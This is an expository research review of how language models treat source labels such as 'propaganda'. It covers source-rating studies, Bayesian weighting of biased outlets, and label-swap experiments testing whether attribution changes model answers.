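# Whether language models understand source labels such as "propaganda", and how to test it

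## What it would mean for a model to understand a source label

A source label is any text given to a language model that identifies or describes the source of a claim. It can be the name of an outlet, a description such as "state propaganda outlet", or a figure for how often the source has been right. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the models constantly read source labels. The labels ought to affect their answers, but it is not obvious that they do. A model may call an outlet propaganda when a user asks about it and then repeat the outlet's claims as fact.

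*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models often repeat information from unreliable sources, even though every model tested could correctly say, when asked separately, which sources were better than others. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could have learned about them in training, and generated documents about each one in the style of different websites. One document, labelled as coming from a fan-fiction site, is a story in which a mother remembers reading that a federal disability institute has a budget of $9.5 billion. In the hardest task, a model received one untrustworthy document, 15 irrelevant pages, and a question that the untrustworthy document answered. The instructions were to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to abstain if in doubt. Every model failed more than 35% of the time,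 and most repeated the unreliable information nearly every time. The bad sources were fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial texts, not state propaganda, and newer models have since replaced those tested (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others).

A chatbot can repeat propaganda because it failed to recognise the source, which needs a different remedy from ignoring a label. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini answered a question about human meat in Ukrainian army warehouses. The model cited an article by the Foundation to Battle Injustice as evidence that the story was true. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, and is under EU and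 US sanctions. The Demos researchers think the model mistook it for a real charity.

A model can also both recognize propaganda and use that recognition in its answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign and rejected it.

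### How models meet sources

Language models learn by predicting how passages continue in large collections of text, much of it from the web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb collections, which developers use for training. State media account for only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each web crawl, but the share is far higher in some smaller languages, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

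A model learns from an outlet's own articles and also learns about the outlet from encyclopedias, news reports and other sources, but it may not connect the two. Articles often reach the model without their web addresses, so it may absorb a claim with no sign of who made it. Developers can also remove an outlet's articles before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter against Russian state propaganda that covers domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a coordinated group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. A model trained on filtered text can still know the network's reputation from what others have written about it.

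A model also encounters sources in its context, the text it is given when it answers. In retrieval, a search system adds documents to the context. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles and asked which country a disputed territory belonged to. The models' agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2, whereas retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. This is good evidence that text in the context changes answers. But the experiment varied only the articles, not what their labels said, so it cannot show whether the models took the source into account.

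Labels in the context can be wrong or missing. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Next to verified sources on the same subject, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted under its own label. On some topics, called data voids, reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns mostly unreliable ones, and even a careful model then has little reliable material to compare a claim with.

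### Naming, reacting and weighing

Suppose a state-controlled outlet reports that its country's army has captured a town and, the next day, that the navy has lost a ship. Three models all correctly call the outlet propaganda, but the first accepts both reports, the second doubts both, and the third doubts the capture but accepts the loss. Asking the models what kind of outlet it is would not reveal these differences.

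That answer is a verbal classification, the text a model produces when someone asks it to name, describe or rate a source. To produce it, a model may need little more than training text in which "RT" often appears near "Russian state broadcaster".

Behavioural use is how far a source's claim moves the model's answer to a question that is not about the source. An experimenter can measure the label's part in this by taking an article that says a town has fallen, changing only the attribution from RT to Reuters, and asking the model whether the town has fallen. If the answer changes, the label had an effect, but it may have had it for a poor reason. The model might answer more cautiously whenever the word "state" appears, or a famous name might shift its answer. Surface pattern matching is reacting to words, names or styles that usually accompany good or bad sources, without using what they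 imply about the claim.

The most demanding ability is changing the answer in the way the source's type implies. A model is weighting sources if it gives a claim more or less influence depending on how trustworthy its source is on that matter. This weighting amounts to source discrimination if it follows reliability itself and carries over to new sources, wordings and topics. Only the model that treated the town and the ship differently has shown any sign of source discrimination, and two reports are weak evidence.

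Animal research has run into the same difficulty. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) discusses experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had given a series of false alarms. Sperber and colleagues think the monkeys had come to treat that individual's calls as noise, which is a simpler explanation than that they understood the call and disbelieved the caller. A model that disregards everything labelled "propaganda" may likewise only be treating the labelled text as noise.

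### What propaganda is

What the label "propaganda" implies depends on what propaganda is, and the everyday meaning is misleading here. Leiter and Leiter quote a standard dictionary in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda* that describes propaganda as "often false or exaggerated". If falsity defined propaganda, the right response would simply be to disbelieve it.

Philosophers mostly reject the idea that propaganda must be false. Jason Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015) gives a well-known counterexample, in which a non-Muslim American politician says "There are Muslims among us." The sentence is true, and it works as a warning against Muslims. *Propaganda about Propaganda*, a hostile review of Stanley's book, grants him this point while disputing most of the rest. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends the older view that propaganda is negative by nature, but it builds on the philosopher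 Sheryl Tuttle Ross's definition of propaganda as a defective message meant to persuade a large group. For Ross, emotional manipulation can make a message defective, as can falsehood.

Some propaganda is not meant to be believed. Hyska (2022), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, discusses the official cult of Hafiz al-Asad in Syria, which presented the president as the country's "premier pharmacist". According to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, whose fieldwork Hyska uses, nobody believed this, including the officials who arranged the praise. The regime was showing that it could fill the media with absurdities and make people recite them.

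For testing models, the best definition of propaganda is communication that a government, party or other organisation controls and puts out to shape what a large audience believes or does politically, whether or not its claims are true. Hyska would call this too narrow, since she accepts that a media system can produce propaganda that no one in it intends, for instance through pressure from advertisers or dependence on official sources. But those cases are rarely labelled, so leaving them out matters little for these tests.

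State media is a separate category. Li and colleagues use the term for outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. This includes both the BBC, which is editorially independent, and RT, which is not. They take their classification from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control, and they don't judge whether an outlet tells the truth. An outlet's classification can change while its articles stay the same. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so 58.3% of the American pages in their English data count as controlled, whereas none would have under the 2024 labels.

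Ownership may also be hidden. Maristany de las Casas distinguishes three kinds of outlet: official channels, which openly speak for a government; state-controlled media, such as RT and Sputnik; and state-linked channels, which do not disclose their connection to a state. A reader cannot tell from a state-linked channel's name that the connection exists.

False news is any false story in the form of a news report, regardless of who made it or why. Satire is often false too, but its writers expect readers to notice. Fiction makes no factual claim. Models have confused all of these with reporting. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the system treated joking Reddit posts and articles from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as factual.

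Labeling an outlet as propaganda also doesn't establish that each text it publishes is propaganda. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results for detecting Russian propaganda, marks whether each document endorses a propaganda narrative. The most common error among the automatic systems tested on it was to flag any document on the topic as supportive. This is an easy mistake for a system that relies on surface patterns, because an article that debunks a story uses most of the same words as one that spreads it.

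### How far a claim should move belief

If propaganda can be true, a reader needs some way to decide how much a claim from a propaganda outlet is worth. Probability theory has one, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1. The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the source, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much the truth of the claim affects whether the source would assert it. It is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim were false.

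Suppose a reader thinks a claim that flatters the government is 50% likely to be true, and then hears a state-controlled outlet make that claim. The outlet would very probably publish it whether or not it was true, say with probability 0.95 if true and 0.85 if false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the reader's odds rise from 1 to 1.12 and their belief rises only slightly, to about 53%.

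Now the same outlet publishes a claim that embarrasses the government. The outlet would often suppress such a claim even if it were true, so the probability of publishing it if it is true is 0.30. The outlet would hardly ever invent such a claim, so the probability of publishing it if it is false is 0.01. The ratio is 30, and belief in the claim rises to about 97%. All these numbers are invented. The table also includes the case in which the outlet had every opportunity to make the claim and did not.

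| Type of claim | Probability of asserting it if true | Probability of asserting it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the outlet asserts it | Belief after the outlet stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering to the government | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% | 25% |
| Embarrassing to the government | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 97% | 41% |

The silence column is calculated from the same numbers. The outlet stays silent about a flattering claim with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, a ratio of one third. Its silence about such a claim is therefore more informative than its announcement of one.

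Understanding "propaganda" therefore means discounting some of an outlet's claims more than others. A model that distrusted them all might give every claim a ratio of 1, which would mean ignoring even the admission, the most valuable thing the outlet published. Or it might treat the label as evidence that a claim is false. That would be right only if the outlet were more likely to assert the claim when it was false than when it was true, which is not the case even for the boastful outlet in the example.

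If twenty websites make the flattering claim and a reader applies the ratio of 1.12 once for each site, belief climbs to about 90%. This calculation is valid only if each site decided independently what to publish. If all twenty copy one script, the other nineteen copies add no evidence beyond the first. A model that grows more confident with every copy is treating the copies as independent, a mistake that a network like Pravda is well placed to exploit.

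Nobody knows these probabilities for a real outlet, but a test of this standard does not need exact figures. An admission should move belief more than a boast, and the test can check whether the model's answers follow that order when the wording and the outlet change. To tell an admission from a boast, the model has to know whose propaganda it is and what that government or party would like people to think, which the word "propaganda" alone does not specify.

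### Competence and motive

Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. They treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, so a vigilant person can still trust others. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people move easily among strangers because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

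A reliable informant, they write, must be both competent and benevolent. Competence means having genuine information, and benevolence means intending to share it with this audience. Both vary with the subject and the circumstances. In their example, an acquaintance called Joan is generally worth trusting on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". She knows as much about prints as before, but the sale has changed her motive.

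Poor competence and a bad motive affect the likelihood ratio differently. Suppose a sincere but careless local paper asserts a claim with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false (again invented figures). The ratio is 1.25, which moves belief from 50% to about 56%, whether the claim flatters the mayor or embarrasses him. For a source with a motive, the ratio depends on which side the claim favors, from 1.12 to 30 in the example above. A single reliability score, such as "accurate 60% of the time", can therefore describe the careless paper fairly well but not the propaganda outlet, whose football results may be as accurate as any other outlet's. Experimenters can check whether a model distinguishes poor competence from a bad motive by stating a source's motive separately from its track record.

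Children learn to judge sources in stages. Sperber and colleagues review studies in which three-year-olds already prefer benevolent and competent informants. Four-year-olds can also predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. This understanding of what dishonesty leads to is much closer than a preference to what one would want from a model that reads the word "propaganda".

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) applies the idea of vigilance to people who learn with AI, using two terms from signal detection theory that apply equally well to models. Sensitivity is how well someone tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much trust they extend overall. A model needs sensitivity to discount claims selectively, because blanket distrust only shifts the criterion, making the model accept fewer true claims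 as well as fewer false ones.

Many tests cannot distinguish the two. In the NPR experiment, chatbots answered 30 questions, all based on false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread, and debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. That is useful to the people who use them, but a chatbot that denied everything favourable to those three governments would have scored 100%. To measure sensitivity, a test also has to include true claims from the same outlets.

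### The sense of "understand"

In this report, a model understands the label "propaganda" if the label leads it to discount claims that serve the source's controllers, while it still accepts the source's admissions and its reports on matters where the controllers have nothing at stake. The model must also do this for outlets, wordings and topics that are new to it, and experiments can test all of these conditions.

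This sense of understanding is narrow. It implies nothing about consciousness, and it does not require anything inside the model to resemble multiplying odds. It also leaves out much of what people know when they understand propaganda. Nobody doubts that there are Muslims in the United States, so no likelihood ratio explains what is wrong with the politician's remark. Selective coverage raises a similar problem. Hyska cites Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's finding that American media gave more coverage, and more sympathetic coverage, to the victims of America's adversaries than to the victims of the United States and its client states. Every one of those articles could have been accurate, so a test that scores one claim at a time would miss the slant.

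The definition also doesn't cover whether a chatbot warns its users. In the Demos study, 30.9% of responses dealt with the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions. A model could weigh such a source appropriately in its answer and still not tell the reader where the claim came from.

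## Asking models to classify and rate sources

The simplest experiment on source labels is to ask a model how credible an outlet is and compare its answer with a professional rating. This tests only how the model classifies outlets in words, but researchers can do it for thousands of outlets at once. The meaning of a good score depends partly on the professional ratings, which many other experiments also use as their standard.

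### How professionals rate outlets

NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, and its customers include AI providers. The company's journalists score each source from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers usually treat sources that score below 60 as unreliable, as in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*.

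The other common yardstick is Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates more than 9,200 outlets for factual reporting and political bias. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) describes its scoring rules, which count an outlet's political position towards its credibility score. MBFC also rates countries for freedom. Of 13 countries that have strained or hostile relations with the United States, it puts all except South Sudan, which it rates higher, under "total oppression". *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) adds that MBFC's political labels seem to follow the American range of acceptable opinion. A model tested on Russian or Chinese outlets could therefore match MBFC's ratings by having learned an American view of foreign media.

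Professional raters agree fairly well on which outlets are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Some of the agreement arises because one of the six sets, the Iffy index, is a list of outlets that MBFC had already rated as low in credibility. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from MBFC, Ad Fontes Media (a ratings company) and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers.

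| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The raters agree about the New York Times but disagree completely about Common Dreams, a left-wing American site. A fixed cut-off enlarges such differences, so comparing how outlets are ranked is safer than counting how many a model calls "reliable". Lin and colleagues merged the sets of ratings into one list of 11,520 websites, using statistical estimates where a rater had not covered a site.

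A single score per outlet also treats all of the outlet's articles as equally good. Lin and colleagues point out that this is rarely if ever true, and that low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. Many sites have no score. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), MBFC's ratings covered only 20.8% of the domains in ordinary search results and 18.7% of those that Google's AI Overviews cited.

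### Ratings from a name alone

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a web address, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. The current version of the study covers 7,523 websites from the merged list and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all since superseded.

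The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50 against the experts, so the newer models were not clearly better. A correlation of 0.50 is less poor than it looks, because some of the experts differ considerably among themselves. The higher agreement between models means that they depart from the experts in similar ways. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which they probably have in common. The models' explanations are consistent with this. For example, GPT-4o gave Reuters a 1.0 and described it as well established and widely respected, wording that could come from an encyclopedia.

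Only 40.9% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Among models from the same company, the larger ones declined more often, usually on little-visited sites, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that models sometimes rated the wrong organisation. Five of the nine treated aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as if it belonged to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose site is aldf.org. Declining is better than rating the wrong organisation, but a chatbot that searches the web will still retrieve documents from sites it has no information about.

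The ratings were also politically skewed. For 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience in the United States, Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's, so that any real difference in quality between left-leaning and right-leaning sites would not count as bias. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. When prompted to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, and when prompted to identify as Independents, they gave ratings closest to the experts'. A model's rating of an outlet therefore depends on the role that the prompt assigns, so researchers cannot treat the rating from one prompt as fixed.

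The more recent *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports better agreement. It had three open-weight models rate 47 American and German outlets, in both languages. The models' ratings were consistently closer to MBFC's than to public opinion. For American outlets, the public opinion they matched best was that of the centre-left. But these outlets were easier to rate because all were well known enough for a survey to have asked the public about them, so the result is weak evidence about obscure ones.

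Wenzel Neves and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had seen the ratings in training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC or AllSides, another organisation that rates media bias, in 1.8% of its explanations. It could have recalled ratings much more often than that, because a model can reproduce a rating without naming the source.

### Judgement or imitation

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models whose ratings of news outlets match experts' ratings also reach them the way experts do. Six models were given the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets, about half of which NewsGuard considers unreliable. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. Two of them, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also rated about a third of the reliable outlets unreliable, so they did well on the unreliable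 ones partly because they were strict with all outlets. The models misclassified reliable outlets more often when the outlets leaned right. Loru and colleagues think this happens because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, not because the models have a partisan preference. On their account, models wrongly reject legitimate right-leaning journalism when it shares some of the vocabulary of extremist rhetoric.

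When the models received only the address, without the homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore do most of the task from memory. They may still have used the homepage when they had it, as Gemini evidently did.

Loru and colleagues also asked each model which words on the homepage had determined its rating. The models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable outlets, and two of them often listed "local news" for reliable ones. This looks like surface pattern matching, since an accurate newspaper also has to mention presidents. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. A stronger test would have added or removed those words and checked whether the rating changed.

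The last part of the study compared a system of Gemini agents with 50 Italian volunteers. Both groups chose and ranked five out of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. On the 27 Italian sites that both assessed, the volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but also judged many reliable ones unreliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparency about ownership in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, whereas the volunteers often put it last and cared more about tone and writing.

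Loru and colleagues conclude that the models imitate judgement. They argue that the models have learned the vocabulary of fact-checking and its usual verdicts, and repeat them without verifying anything. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking.

The first half of this claim is well supported, because a model that rates a site from its address alone cannot have checked the site. The evidence for the contrast with people is much weaker. The volunteers followed the full procedure and did no better than chance. The study did not measure how they reached their verdicts, and it takes the idea that people deliberate about accuracy from earlier psychological research.

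Remembering a reputation is also a normal part of how people judge news. In Scientific American, researchers who had asked models to rate headlines argue that models match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Yet they also say that human readers draw on expectations about the source, such as whether it has a history of careful reporting or is known for exaggeration. Very few people have checked Reuters's record themselves, and most who trust it rely on what they have heard. If a model has learned a correct reputation in the same way, it has knowledge that could improve its answers, even if it recites that reputation mechanically.

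This reply is convincing for famous outlets if the model applies their reputations when it answers other questions, but no rating study tests whether it does. The reply doesn't help with a site that nobody has written about. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could plant false reputations by setting up fake websites that review news sources.

### Judging the text instead of the name

A model that has no information about an outlet can still infer a lot about its reliability from its articles. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Online News Publishers via Article Classification*, Pratelli, Petrocchi and Pinelli (2024) trained a highly effective classifier to predict a publisher's NewsGuard level from the content of single articles. A model that rates a site accurately from its homepage may therefore be relying more on recognising a type of writing than on checking facts. *Reliability Criteria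 for News Websites* (2024) found that ordinary readers use writing style and website design more often than experts do, though a propaganda site can easily copy both.

Style is hard to separate from truth in these experiments. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated 466 credible news items above 490 false claims in every topic. But all the credible items came from the Associated Press and NPR, while the false claims had been in circulation before fact-checkers collected them, so professional writing could account for some of the gap. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* partly guards against this problem by testing a classifier on outlets that were absent from its training data. The classifier then can't succeed by memorising one outlet's house style, though it could still rely on writing habits that many propaganda outlets share.

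Another approach replaces the overall verdict with narrower questions. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and human experts, who did not see the publishers' names, about 352 Italian news articles. They measured agreement between GPT-4o and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 on whether an article negatively targets a person or group, but only 0.21 on how biased it is and 0.17 on how sensational it is, mainly because GPT-4o saw bias and sensationalism where the experts saw none. Reducing the possible answers from four to two raised the last two figures to 0.48 and 0.55. All these figures exclude articles on which the experts disagreed with each other, which were probably the hardest.

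Early systems for detecting propaganda labelled whole articles as propaganda or not. Since 2019, many researchers have instead looked for particular techniques in the text. A widely used list has 14 of them, including loaded language, flag-waving and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of something else). *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 came close to the best specialised systems at identifying these techniques in 2023.

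It is less clear which answers the systems should match. Sahitaj and colleagues gave three people 355 tweets that an earlier project had labelled as propaganda about Russia's war in Ukraine, and asked them to pick the main technique in each. All three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. When the choice was between three broad groups of techniques, they all agreed on 27.9%. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.12 for the techniques and 0.21 for the groups. Agreement was low partly because one tweet often uses several techniques, so people who notice the same ones can still disagree about which is the main one.

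Annotators agreed more when Llama 3.3 had first marked and labelled the suspicious passages. But they could see the model's labels, so they may have been agreeing with the model more than with each other. The model gave 94% of tweets the same overall label in all five runs, even though the researchers shuffled the examples and definitions in its prompt. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were right.

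What counts as propaganda was itself unsettled. Llama found none in 94 of the 4,534 tweets that the earlier project had labelled as propaganda. The researchers reread these 94 and decided that 30 were fairly clear propaganda, while most of the others were news reports, discussion or opinion. They added that a reader who didn't know the context could easily mistake many of the 30 for ordinary news or opinion.

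Technique detection also doesn't test what a model knows about a source. A charity's famine appeal may be full of loaded language and still be accurate, and a state news agency may falsely announce the capture of a town in two plain sentences that contain none of the 14 techniques.

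## Experiments that change only the source label

Asking a model to rate an outlet does not show whether the outlet's name affects the model's answers to other questions. Comparing how a model handles articles from two outlets does not show this either, because the articles also differ in content. If a model accepts a Reuters report and rejects one from RT, the reason may be that the Reuters report was more plausible.

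In a label swap, the experimenter keeps the text and the question the same and changes only the attribution, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the label. In most experiments, researchers present the options in more than one order, because models often favour an answer for its position. They also either invent the facts or first record what the model answers without a label, because the model may have learned something about the topic in training.

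### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran a label swap with fictional facts and sources. They took 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and altered one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that conflict on a single point. A model reads both tables and a question, such as what Sarah Kim's nationality is, and picks one of two answers. No model can have learned the answer in training, and neither version is better written, because both are plain tables.

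The sources were government agencies (such as the "Civil Registry" of a fictional place), newspapers with typical American names, private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. No real outlets were used, so the results concern types of source rather than the reputation of any particular source.

Schuster and colleagues measured how much the labels changed the probability that a model gave to an answer:

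preference = probability of answer A with labels − probability of answer A without labels

In a made-up example, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a label. The experimenter then attributes the table that supports A to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 0.75. The model's preference for the agency on this question is 0.75 − 0.55 = +0.20. Subtracting 0.55 removes any preference for A that has nothing to do with sources. The researchers averaged the result over all the pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

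The study tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 favoured a table with a source over one marked as having no source available. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private people and social media users. The overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

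Part of this ranking is sensible, since a civil registry is a better source for a date of birth than a stranger on social media. But the invented agencies had nothing to gain from any of the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would trust a government less when it reports its own army's losses. A model that has only learned to favour official-sounding names would produce the same ranking, and a state outlet could easily mislead it.

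The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting tables. They made 15 comparisons with each of 13 models, giving 195 cases. In 139 of these, the model's stated preference went in the same direction as the preference it showed when resolving conflicts, but was significantly stronger. In 38, about a fifth, it was reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people when resolving conflicts but rated older people as more credible when asked. Direct questions therefore tend to exaggerate how much a model relies on a source, and can get the direction of its preference wrong.

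### Copies and sources

A model that weighs sources should respond to the number of independent sources behind a claim and ignore how many times the same text is repeated. Schuster and colleagues separated these effects by pitting social media users against a government agency in three ways. The last column of the table gives the average change in the models' preference relative to a single user against the agency, in percentage points of probability.

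| How the social media claim appeared | Number of users | Copies of the table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |
| One table that named both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media table's answer whenever that table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government agency's answer when one table named two users. This is close to the opposite of what the evidence warrants, since only a second user could add anything new. A network of websites could therefore overcome a model's preference for better sources by publishing the same story, without making any of its sites look more credible.

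Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them helped only partly, and in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repetition, using only newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. Repeating an unattributed claim against a government agency changed the model's preference by 9.6 points, down from 45.9 before the training. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. This remedy has been tried only on one small model and on tables, and a real propaganda network can reword its copies.

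### Experts, majorities and stated accuracy

A label can also describe a source without naming it. Ravikiran and Vohra (September 2026) audited such descriptions, which they call source cues, in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each question appeared in 11 versions, for a total of 220,000 outputs. One version had no cue, seven attributed the same wrong option to different sources (for example, "A subject expert chose option X"), and the other three were controls.

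The main measure is the percentage of questions on which a model switched to the wrong option named in the cue, out of those it had answered correctly without a cue. Overall, the models switched in 41.1% of cases when the cue mentioned an expert and 12.5% when it said that most people had chosen the option. The last three columns show the results when the cue described the source only by how often it was correct (20%, 50% or 90% of the time).

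| Model | Expert | Majority | Student | Another AI | Correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Following an expert more readily than a crowd is reasonable on a difficult academic question. The models were correct 84.9% of the time when the expert cue pointed to the right option, compared with 49.2% without a cue. Deferring to experts would therefore have worked well if the experts had usually been right. For this reason, Ravikiran and Vohra treat the switches as a sign of unstable answers and do not claim that every switch was irrational.

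The accuracy figures are a better test of source weighting because we can calculate how the three cues should compare. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time does twice as well as guessing. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine options, the likelihood ratio for the option it picks is 0.20 / (0.80 / 9), or 2.25. The ratio is 9 for a source that is right 50% of the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. A model that used the stated accuracy should therefore switch much more often at 90% than at 20%.

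Gemma showed this pattern clearly and Claude showed part of it. Qwen switched answers on more than a quarter of the questions regardless of the figure, so it seems to have responded to the suggested answer itself rather than to the information about its source. GPT-5.4 also hardly responded to the figure, but it rarely switched. It had answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a cue, so a source that was right 90% of the time would on average have been a better guide than its own first answer. However, the measure counts only the questions it first got right, and it may have been more confident on those.

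### Real outlets and shops

When a label names a real source, whatever a model has learned about that source can affect its answer. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content, attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking.

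The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event side by side. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices largely followed the names, so the models chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

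Some of these preferences depended on the subject, as they should if the models weigh sources well. When choosing readings for a seminar, the models preferred the paper labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons involving that label on medical papers, but only 19% on computer vision papers. This could reflect knowledge of where the journal is competent or, more simply, that its name and medical vocabulary often occur together in training text. Khan and colleagues found less variation by topic for news outlets, which cover many subjects.

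Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, extended the method to web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. They first worked out which websites each of 12 models favoured, then swapped the websites' labels between pairs of items that met the same requirements. For every model in all three domains, an item did better under the favoured label, by between 2.5 and 64.7 percentage points, although a few of the smallest differences could be due to chance.

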